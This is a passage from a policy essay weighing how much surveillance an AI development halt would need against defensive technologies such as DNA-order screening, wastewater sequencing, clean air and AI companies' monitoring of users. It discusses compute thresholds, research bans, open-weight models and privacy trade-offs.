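| Yearly fall in the computation needed | After two years | After five years | After ten years |
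|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 79 years | 10 years | 113 days |
| Threefold | 35 years | 1.3 years | 2 days |
| Sixfold | 9 years | 15 days | under 3 minutes |
| Sixtyfold | 32 days | 13 seconds | 17 billionths of a second |

The bottom row cannot be a long-term forecast, because nobody could train a useful model in 17 billionths of a second. But two years at that rate would cut the job to a month. The measurements are also very rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much capability rose each year for a fixed amount of training compute, and found values from 0.1 to 1.6 on its own scale.

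Besides being too slow, a gaming card has too little memory. The weights of the largest open models total about a terabyte, according to Peter Barnett, while a good gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Just holding such a model would take about thirty cards, and training needs more memory than running does. A hobbyist would also need the training data, and some of the measured progress comes from better data that companies keep private.

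The table also relies on the assumption that methods developed in data centres work equally well on small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that they may not. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If the compute needed fell threefold each year for ten years, the run on the gaming card would use less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and a method that helps greatly at 10^24 FLOP may help little in a run that small.

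A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. If that is right, researchers confined to small experiments would find fewer improvements, and the times in the table would arrive later. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued instead that progress comes mostly from small experiments. How much surveillance a long halt would need depends heavily on who is right.

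Finally, the draft deliberately starts its ban below the level it treats as dangerous. If a dangerous model would take a thousand times as much computation with current methods, threefold progress a year would need about six more years to close the gap. It would then be eleven or twelve years, not five, before a single card could do the run in a year. That would be long enough for the ten-year pause some researchers have proposed, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind.

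People could get there sooner by linking many machines. Plan A estimates that one frontier model would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, matching that model after five years would take only about one device in 2,500 to 5,000, or two to four million out of ten billion. Criminals have infected that many computers before without their owners noticing. Slow connections would still make the work very inefficient. Even so, Plan A's reassuring figure would last only if algorithmic progress were slowed, so counting chips would not be enough.

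Peter Barnett lists several ways governments could respond if people learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the number of chips allowed in them, which he says would make tracking more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or have intelligence agencies search for the training operations. A provider that scanned all its customers' traffic for such patterns would be carrying out mass surveillance, even if it read none of their messages. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

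### Banning the research instead

MIRI proposes stopping algorithmic progress before home computers become dangerous. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, especially ways that use less computation, and into training across scattered computers. It also restricts work on making AI chips more efficient or manufacturing them in new ways. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

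An international body would sort the restricted work into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned category. Governments would have to make sure nobody funded, hosted, taught or published banned research, or helped anyone else do it. The body could also extend the restrictions to other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired designs, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

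Even an imperfect ban could be useful. If secret work and leaks still reduced the computation needed by 1.3-fold a year, it would take about 22 years, instead of five, before the gaming card could match a 10^24 FLOP run by running for a year. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Under the ban, a discovery of that size would bring the date forward by more than seven years, and inspectors might get no warning.

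Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of these are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ perhaps a million people, and several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

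American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working close to them, and keep track of where they were employed. They could also place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden projects. The draft permits medium-sized training runs only if developers use approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would suggest to inspectors that somebody had done forbidden research.

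The draft also supplies the legal protection that Joy left out when he asked scientists to report violations at great personal sacrifice. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, employers could not punish them, and contracts that required silence would be void. The draft would support other researchers too, and it cites as a precedent a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Penalties for offenders could be severe, though. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

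### Targeted monitoring or the policing of knowledge?

Monitoring 5,000 employees of AI companies would be targeted, because officials would select them for the work they do. The United States already vets a larger number of people who handle dangerous pathogens. But the officials would be looking for knowledge rather than a virus or a chip, and in that respect the research ban comes closer than any other AI proposal to what Joy asked for in 2000. Nuclear secrecy shows that monitoring can be targeted and still police knowledge.

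The number of people monitored stays small only if forbidden discoveries require rare skills. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they admit that a search for a different kind of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers might never have worked for an AI company or attended a conference, so nobody would think to interview them. To find them, a government would have to extend its list from thousands of people towards the millions with basic knowledge, or monitor what the public read and wrote about AI. Scher and colleagues propose neither in their draft, and accept that it might miss such projects.

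Interviews could also be more frightening than they sound. A researcher who had left China for California might have to answer questions from Chinese officials while her parents still lived in Shanghai. The draft lets the researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which would help if she had an American passport but not if China still counted as her home state. It also says reports should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Still, officials would need to ask only about her work, whereas the FBI asked about nuclear scientists' friends and politics.

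Peter Barnett points out other ways the monitoring of researchers could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate, and a government might not let foreigners inspect its classified research even if it was obeying the rules. The small number of top researchers helps, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This would no longer help if AI systems could do the research themselves.

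Under American free-speech law, the government has fairly wide power over how people use large computers and which research it pays for, but controls on publication would face a much harder test. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with controls on the publication and funding of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The funding controls would resemble the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. For publication, the Supreme Court held in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that there is a heavy presumption against any attempt to stop it in advance. In April 2000, the month Wired published Joy's essay, a federal appeals court ruled in Junger v. Daley that the source code of an encryption program is protected speech, although the government may still regulate it if it has strong enough reasons.

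The precedents in the draft do not settle the matter. The draft relies partly on the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, but notes that nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case before a higher court could decide. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use inventions they have submitted for a patent, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But that law applies to people who bring their inventions to the government. Export rules may be more useful, because American companies already need a licence to share certain technologies with foreigners, even in the same office. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a narrow rule against publishing detailed training methods than to a rule against teaching a branch of mathematics.

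### Models that anyone can run

The monitoring could spread beyond data centres much sooner if someone released a fully trained dangerous model. Peter Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. He thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if, with or without modification, it could cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build a model that could.

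If the weights of such a model became public, thousands of people might download them before any government reacted. Deleting the original would then achieve little. Even a company that had destroyed every copy could not prove it, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and developers save many versions along the way. A government that wanted to stop people from using the model would have to find small clusters, and perhaps private computers, all over the world. This would be very close to the search that Postrel described, and it could become necessary without any further algorithmic progress.

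Plan A tries to avoid that search by banning the training of new open-weight models from about 2030. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls this a real loss of freedom but suspects that companies might stop giving away their best models anyway. A recent open model cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that anyone would spend $10 billion on one in 2030 and then give it away. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, and he expects these models to match the hacking abilities of today's most restricted models within 6 to 12 months.

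As compensation, Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that other companies with enough compute could build their own. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the compensation. The ban would need little surveillance, since few organisations can afford to train such models. But it works only if nobody releases or steals a dangerous model first. *The Closing Window* gives good reasons to think governments could not reverse a mistake.

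### Who could read the conversations?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A published soon after it, argues that inspectors could stay inside data centres and still end up monitoring nearly everyone. By its account, the plan would put optical taps on the cables in data centres, making it physically possible for governments to read everything users send to an AI and everything it sends back. Plan A predicts that people will use AI for almost everything. The critique argues that a government could therefore monitor anyone who ran a business, designed a product or planned an election campaign, and compares this to having access to every file on a person's computer.

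Plan A addresses this danger with zero data retention, which Alexander had cited in the plan's defence. According to the critique, this guarantee covers very little. Plan A would cap the compute for consumer services with full zero retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or one chip for every 80,000 people. Services with only a probabilistic guarantee could use up to 100 million, and those with no guarantee could use up to 100 billion, a million times the first cap. Private services would also have to use less capable models.

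These are ceilings, so they don't show how much compute each category would use. Ordinary people might do a lot of their everyday chatting with AI on 100,000 chips. But they would probably have to give up their privacy to use AI for a large project, and as they relied on AI for more of their work, the share of their use that stayed private would shrink.

The promise would also be easy to break. Plan A includes elaborate arrangements to stop America and China from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to make them respect their citizens' privacy. According to the critique, the plan has "a hope, which is not a plan". One reader argued that the governments and companies carrying out any such plan would always prefer a version that gave them more power, and asked why China would choose Plan A over the same plan without zero retention.

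One of Plan A's authors, replying for the AI Futures Project, wrote that the potential for surveillance would be worse under every other course the scenario considers, except perhaps a full shutdown of AI development. He conceded that governments could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but said this was equally true of the alternatives. He asked whether the critic had a way to stop governments from being authoritarian. He also wrote that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with far more zero-retention use.

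That last answer matters most, because if the plan can do without most of the logging, then the logging is not needed to verify a halt, and people who object to it can ask for its removal without rejecting the agreement. But the author's concession is hard to reconcile with the reasons for monitoring use. Somebody has to notice if a user asks an AI to design a more efficient successor or a biological weapon, and records make that much easier. A halt that began before AI could do such work would largely avoid the problem, which is why both MIRI's draft and Peter Barnett call for governments to act early.

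### Publishing the research

Plan A also offers an alternative to spying on researchers. Under what it calls total research transparency, anyone in the world could see the training code, designs and experimental results that an AI company's own researchers can see, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret. An employee of METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this openness would make it almost trivial to check whether companies were obeying a rule, and that researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to point out violations.

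The METR employee had recently helped produce a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems, and found the existing arrangements very awkward. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

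Openness would reduce the need for interviews and informers at any company that complied, because its research would already be public. It would also make secrecy suspicious in itself, much as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But it would not reveal projects that outsiders didn't know about, so governments would still need whistleblowers and spies to find them.

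Companies have become less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that they were especially secretive about training data and compute. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that the industry used to be more open. OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed research on the effects of larger training runs in 2022. Total transparency would require much more disclosure than those papers and, as the METR employee acknowledges, would nearly eliminate some extremely valuable trade secrets.

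It would also take away much of the United States' lead over China, and China might not think the agreement worth having. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and expresses doubt that China, a rising power ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, would accept such an invasive deal to avoid falling behind. The plan's author answered that whichever country was behind would have more reason to want an agreement.

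Publishing research also does not settle which research to forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning after its release. Everyone hears about it, American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to one. According to the critique, the plan has no procedure for such disputes, although each country would be able to cripple the other's computing industry. The author replied that he was open to a better system, but thought transparency would improve on the present situation even without one.

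The same episode shows a more serious problem with using openness in place of surveillance. The scenario acknowledges that the Chinese discovery would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. Publication lets outsiders check what a company is doing, but it also gives efficient training methods to people nobody is checking, which brings dangerous work closer to being possible on home computers. Plan A tries to limit this by having most improvements come from more compute, not better algorithms. MIRI's draft would forbid publication of the banned research and have the researchers monitored instead. The METR employee expects that governments will have to settle for less than total transparency, with outside auditors working inside the companies. Fewer of the methods would spread that way, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

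## How much surveillance would defensive technology need?

Most people who rejected relinquishment in 2000 wanted to build defences against the dangerous technologies instead. But somebody usually has to notice an attack before a defence can stop it, so defensive technology may need surveillance too. Defences vary enormously in how many watchers they need and how much those watchers would learn about ordinary people.

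### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler argued that attempts to suppress nanotechnology would fail. He thought rivals could verify a treaty limiting such work only if each let the other's specialists watch its research closely and continuously. He instead proposed active shields, automated or partly automated systems designed to protect without threatening anyone.

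His clearest example was weapons in space that would fire only when their sensors detected a mass missile launch. Their builders could make them unable to tell one country's missiles from another's, and no general would give them daily orders. Other countries could inspect their design and manufacture to confirm this without learning how to build such weapons. Very little of the inspection would involve the public.

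This works for missiles because a mass launch is easy to recognise and has no innocent explanation. Microscopic machines are much harder to spot. On a mailing list in 1997, Bostrom asked whether a shield against them would be a wall or something that permeated the whole area, since an attacker could blow a hole in a wall. Sandberg (1997) replied that living things have the same problem, and have both a skin around them and an immune system throughout the inside. By that analogy, the shield would need sensors throughout the territory it protected, among the people who lived there.

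Drexler expected that whoever led in nanotechnology and AI would hold more power than anyone in history. He relied on checks and balances, public scrutiny and the rule of law to control that power, and pointed out that democratic governments can already imprison and kill their citizens but are restrained enough to live with. This is a reasonable hope, but a defender of relinquishment could also hope that the same safeguards would restrain the inspectors who enforce it.

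Foresight Institute's *safety accidents and abuse*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler cowrote, describes a way to reduce the need for surveillance. Researchers would work by remote control in sealed laboratories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, behind walls a centimetre thick. They could build anything they liked, but only information could leave. Regulators would check the seal, and the work would stay confidential. But the information could include the design of a weapon, which is what worried Joy. The chapter assumes that somebody will eventually evade the rules. It also warns that cheap manufacturing will make surveillance equipment cheaper, and that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched".

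### Freitas on finding runaway replicators

The most detailed analysis of what a shield would have to detect appeared within weeks of Joy's essay. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast self-copying robots could consume all life on Earth. Robert Freitas worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. He estimated that the smallest plausible robot would weigh about 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The carbon in living things could supply about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of robots. If the robots multiplied exponentially,

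time = 100 seconds × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or about two hours.

Heat makes such a fast attack impractical. Building a kilogram of robots would probably release about 100 megajoules, so a swarm that finished in two hours would incinerate the plants it was feeding on. Freitas thought climate monitors would immediately notice warming of about 4°C, and a swarm that finished in less than about 20 months would exceed that. A slower swarm might escape thermal monitoring, but it would take many years, and people could find it by sampling soil, water and air.

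Freitas recommended that satellites continuously monitor the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. This would hardly affect anyone's privacy, because a satellite that measures heat doesn't record names or conversations, and most of its false alarms would presumably be fires and factories.

Some attacks would leave much less time. Freitas considered airborne robots that ran on sunlight and built themselves from gases in the air. They might block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later. He suggested keeping defensive robots ready at a million sites, roughly one per town. If each site released 88 kilograms of them, together they could sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about a day. But by the time the hostile robots blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, each person's lungs might already contain some 10,000 of them. He proposed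 inspecting or quarantining birds and insects as they passed through the nets, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to people.

Malicious attackers would be even harder to stop. Their robots could multiply quietly before switching to destruction. Freitas wanted defenders to catch them while they were still multiplying, which he said required "a commitment to extensive surveillance by the defensive authorities". He illustrated this with two calculations.

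A human body contains about 10^14 cells, including bacteria. If a defensive robot needs 100 seconds to enter a cell and look for intruders, and every cell needs a check once a day (about 10^5 seconds), the body needs

10^14 × 100 / 10^5 = 10^11 robots

They would fill about a tenth of a cubic centimetre. Checking every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year would take around 10^21 robots. These would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 0.1 per cent as much power as humanity did in 2000.

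This is the most physically intrusive monitoring anyone in the debate described, since it would reach inside every living person. Yet it might reveal less about people's lives than Bostrom's panopticon, because the robots would look for other robots and wouldn't record what anyone said or did. The danger is that someone could reprogram them. A robot that can enter a cell and identify its contents could presumably also look for traces of illegal drugs or read its host's genes.

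Freitas did not say who the "defensive authorities" would be or whether people could refuse the robots. A right to refuse would weaken the shield, because hostile robots could replicate safely in the body of anyone who opted out. Postrel's inspectors would face the same problem with any remote cabin they did not search.

Besides defensive measures, Freitas called for a form of fine-grained relinquishment: an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with computer simulations allowed to continue. He wanted to sample land, sea and air for hostile robots only once the technology was advanced enough to justify it.

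### Joy's reply and Kurzweil's "immune" responses

In his Wired essay, Joy had already objected that Drexler's shield would itself be extremely dangerous. He argued that nothing could prevent it "from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere", much as a person's immune system can attack healthy tissue. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Joy gave Freitas much the same answer late in 2000, calling a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

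Random mistakes would not matter much. The robots in Freitas's larger calculation would examine about 10^19 cells a second. If they wrongly destroyed one cell in 10^15, the whole living world would lose 10,000 cells a second, far fewer than a single human body replaces. The serious danger is a mistake that all the robots make together, such as treating wheat as hostile after a faulty update. Freitas preferred defensive robots that could not copy themselves, so that a mistake could not multiply. But the shield would still depend on whoever wrote the updates, which would give that person extraordinary power.

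A false alarm can do more damage in a defensive shield than in an inspection. An inspector who wrongly suspects a laboratory wastes its time, and the owner can complain. A shield that has only a few hours to respond must act before the owner can contest the alarm.

Like More, Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban would mainly hold back the responsible groups who could develop defences. They compared their intended response to how people fight fires, from household extinguishers to aircraft that drop retardant on forests. Against deliberate abuse, they recommended more monitoring and defences set up in advance. They also quoted Joy as saying in late 2003 that people should "give the good guys a head start", and treated this as an admission. But the remark is consistent with his earlier view, because restricting everyone else is one way to provide a head start.

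In his October 2000 article, Kurzweil listed "immune" responses designed for each technology alongside regulators and the computer-assisted police surveillance he also favoured. He saw defensive technology as an addition to that surveillance, not a substitute. He said balancing privacy against protection would be a profound challenge but did not say where the balance should lie.

Kurzweil estimated that computer viruses do less than a tenth of 1 per cent as much harm as computers and networks do good, and he took some comfort from this. He did not mention that, although antivirus software may examine every file on a computer, the owner chooses it, gets the warning and can remove it. A defence can therefore inspect a great deal without giving a government much power, as long as it reports to the person it protects. But Kurzweil expected the response to deadly replicators to be "vastly more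 intense", and a government that feared a plague would be unlikely to let each owner decide whether to install the scanner. *Molecular Manufacturing and 21st Century Policing* asks whether surveillance states would use nanotechnology to become more tyrannical or whether personal freedom would grow along with the technology, and finds no easy answer.

### Screening orders for DNA

Nobody has built an active shield against nanotechnology, but some biological defences are already in use. In 2005, when Kurzweil and Joy objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza genome, they also asked for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against new viruses. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is one defence that requires far less effort.

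A scientist can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company. Before filling the order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the closest match is a controlled organism, an employee reviews the order. The company also checks the customer's name, institution and delivery address, looks for the customer on sanctions lists, and may ask what the DNA is for. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do this voluntarily and keep the records for at least eight years.

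Screening is targeted monitoring, because the companies check only people who order synthetic DNA, and most of the public never does. It resembles the select agent rules, but it applies before anyone has the pathogen. It can also miss dangerous orders. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins that seemed most likely to work, though the team did not make any of them to test whether they did.

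A buyer can also divide an order among several companies, so that none of them sees the whole. To catch this, the companies would have to share information about their customers, so better security would mean more surveillance. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for them to share data to find malicious customers. Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. SecureDNA, a free system, checks encrypted sequences, so its operators do not learn what a laboratory has ordered, and the laboratory does not get a readable list of dangerous sequences.

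The legal duty to screen is weak. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required every American supplier to screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

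### Searching sewage for new diseases

Health agencies can also look for signs of an outbreak without testing anyone individually. Infected people shed many kinds of virus into the sewers, and one sample from a treatment plant can represent hundreds of thousands of people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national programme in 2020 to track the coronavirus this way. Most wastewater tests look for known pathogens, but metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. It might therefore reveal an unexpected engineered virus, perhaps because an unfamiliar sequence becomes steadily more common.

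The warning would still come fairly late. Suppose infections in a city of a million people double every three days, and analysts notice the virus once 1 per cent of residents have it. Growth from one case to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, or 40 days. A method ten times as sensitive would give the warning ten days earlier.

Sequencing everything in a sample means sequencing any human DNA in it too. In 2023 University of Florida researchers who had started out looking for wildlife DNA reported recovering human DNA from rivers, footprints on a beach and the air of a room. Some of it was good enough to reveal a person's sex, likely ancestry or inherited risk of disease. A laboratory can filter out human sequences and delete them, but the public has to trust it to do so.

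Officials can learn little about any one resident from a whole city's sewage, but a sample from a single building can lead them to individuals. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of one student dormitory, tested 311 people, and found two infected students who had no symptoms. This may have prevented an outbreak, and few people would object to it. But police could use the same sewers for criminal investigations. In 2018 Nature reported that Chinese police had used sewage tests to help trace and arrest a drug manufacturer.

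Much of this is legally unsettled. No US federal statute specifically covers human DNA in sewage. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that police need no warrant to search rubbish left out for collection, but it has not said whether the same applies to sewage. European data protection law covers genetic data that can be linked to an identifiable person, and a directive that took effect in 2025 requires countries to set up systems for monitoring wastewater for public health. Rules that banned police use and samples from single buildings, except in an outbreak, would remove much of the privacy risk while keeping most of the early warning.

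### Defences that watch nobody

Other defences against disease need no information about people at all. Ventilation, filters and certain ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs in indoor air, whoever breathed them out. In a standard model of airborne infection,

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

and doubling the flow of clean air halves the dose. If people in a room had a 20 per cent chance of catching a disease, twice as much clean air would reduce it to about 11 per cent.

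A defence of this kind can stop an epidemic without being perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, measures that block 60 per cent of transmission bring the number down to one, and the outbreak stops growing. Reusable respirators could protect the workers who keep electricity and food supplies running. A good mask is a much cheaper version of the protective suit that Lessig's students wanted for every American.

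These measures also help against ordinary flu and laboratory accidents, which are hard to police because nobody intends them. But clean air does not stop a disease that spreads through food or attacks crops, and the equipment has to be in place before the outbreak. Scientists usually have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it. Vaccination does not require surveillance either, though a government may choose to check who has been vaccinated, as many did during the Covid pandemic by requiring certificates for travel or entry to restaurants.

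### How AI companies monitor their users

Companies that sell access to powerful AI models rely much more on surveillance. Software called a classifier examines users' messages and the model's answers, and estimates whether they concern something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. The company can then block the answer, close the account or have an employee review the conversation. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger classifiers to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

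OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its systems detected a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviewed the conversation and could tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not reporting people at risk of suicide, to respect their privacy. Two months later it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. It could make this estimate only because its software can analyse private conversations on a vast scale.

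Reports to outside bodies have become common in one area, child sexual abuse material. American law requires companies to report apparent material if they find it, but not to search for it. OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the same period of 2024. Part of the increase probably came from more users and new ways to upload images.

Monitoring has caught serious attackers too. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It detected the group only after the attacks had begun, but without monitoring it might not have detected them at all.

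The Canadian case that Alexander mentioned shows how such systems tend to expand. OpenAI closed the future killer's account in June 2025 but did not call the police, because it decided the conversations did not show an imminent threat. After the shootings in February 2026, it said it would have reported the account under its revised rules. Each missed killer creates pressure to report more people, while needless police visits get much less attention. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each week, OpenAI would get 80,000 weekly false alarms.

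Companies also verify the identity of some customers. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government ID from some organisations before they could use certain models through its API. That year it also said it would give vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of GPT-5, and in February 2026 it offered people working in cybersecurity fuller access if they verified their identity. These checks affect fewer people than scanning everybody's messages and let legitimate experts do more, but they attach a real name to conversations about sensitive subjects.

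A company that holds such records may not control what happens to them. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The order lasted several months, and the court later told the company to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not suspected of anything and had no part in the dispute.

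Scanning every user's conversations is mass surveillance, even when a company does it. Users can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but so can attackers. Monitoring therefore protects people only if the most dangerous models remain closed, and a government that relied on it would be tempted to restrict open ones. Plan A proposed banning new open-weight models as part of restraining AI, but the main alternative to restraint may also need such a ban.

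### Buterin's case for defence without central watchers

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to design a strategy that avoids both uncontrolled AI and a powerful authority to control it. In his November 2023 essay, My Techno-Optimism, he called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He argued that freedom survives more easily where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland. He therefore proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier, especially those that do not require anyone to take charge.

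Cleaner air and more secure software fit this description well, as do zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that lets a person prove a statement without revealing anything else. In principle, an AI company could use them to confirm that a customer is a licensed biologist without learning which one. But if that customer tried to make a weapon, the company would not know whom to report. A system could let several independent bodies jointly identify the customer, but this would restore some of the central power that Buterin wants to avoid.

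Decentralised defence works only if protection is cheap and effective enough to keep up with attack. It would fail in Bostrom's hypothetical world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, because air filters and encryption can't protect a city from an explosion. Buterin thinks the prospects are better in biology and computer security, where small improvements by many people add up. Nobody knows whether this would still be true against much more capable AI.

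He acknowledged in a second essay, in January 2025, that defenders might need more time. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that was not enough, building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not stop an opponent's machines without stopping all the others. They would not have to know what any machine was computing. Once the hardware was in place, the scheme would need very little surveillance, though inspectors would still have to find the older chips that could run without a signature.

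### Restraint and defence compared

The approaches differ most in how many people they watch and what the watchers learn.

| Approach | People watched | How many | Data collected | Who holds it | When watching could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment | Companies, perhaps computer users | He did not say | Laboratory work and files | An inspectorate he did not describe | Not while the knowledge remains dangerous |
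| AI halt under MIRI's draft | Data-centre operators and AI researchers | Thousands or tens of thousands | Chips, computing work, research | Governments and an international body | When the halt does |
| Infrared satellites | Nobody in particular | None individually | Heat | Space agencies | Not while replicators are a threat |
| Freitas's cell monitors | Everyone | Billions | Contents of cells | "Defensive authorities" | Not while replicators are a threat |
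| DNA screening | Buyers of synthetic DNA | A small part of the population | Sequences, names, addresses | DNA companies | Not while people can misuse DNA |
| Wastewater monitoring | Everyone using a sewer, as a group | Often hundreds of thousands per plant | Genes of germs, possibly of people | Health agencies and laboratories | At any time, but early warning would end too |
| Monitoring of AI use | Customers | Hundreds of millions | Conversations, sometimes identity | AI companies | Not while models are open to misuse |
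| Clean air and respirators | Nobody | None | None | Nobody | There is nothing to end |

The objection that critics raised against relinquishment does not apply to clean air, respirators, secure software or satellites that detect only heat. It mostly does not apply to DNA screening either, as long as companies can recognise dangerous orders without compiling a shared record of every biologist's work. Whether it applies to wastewater monitoring depends on how many people share the pipe and whether the police can see the results. It does apply to monitoring AI users, and Freitas's cell monitors would be far worse if anyone could change their instructions. People who oppose relinquishment because of the surveillance it would require have no good reason to prefer a defensive system that inspects everyone's body.

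Defence also has to last as long as the danger does. A halt might end after ten years, but people who let a dangerous technology spread would have to watch for attacks indefinitely, and the number of possible attackers would grow as the technology became cheaper. Restrictions can limit that number for a while, which would give people time to install the defences that don't require surveillance.

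## Is tyranny more likely with an AI halt or without one?

If companies go on to build AI that can outthink people and replace soldiers, today's conditions won't last, and the result could be tyranny. People who fear that an AI halt would lead to tyranny usually compare it with life today instead of with that future. Their objection defeats a halt only if halting raises the overall risk of tyranny and that increase outweighs the danger the halt averts.

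### Why lasting totalitarianism might rival extinction

*The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last longer. Caplan thought this was mostly an accident. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China were most stable when their governments were starving millions of people, and they softened only after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders were no longer willing to accept such suffering to keep control. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind rivals who may eventually overthrow it.

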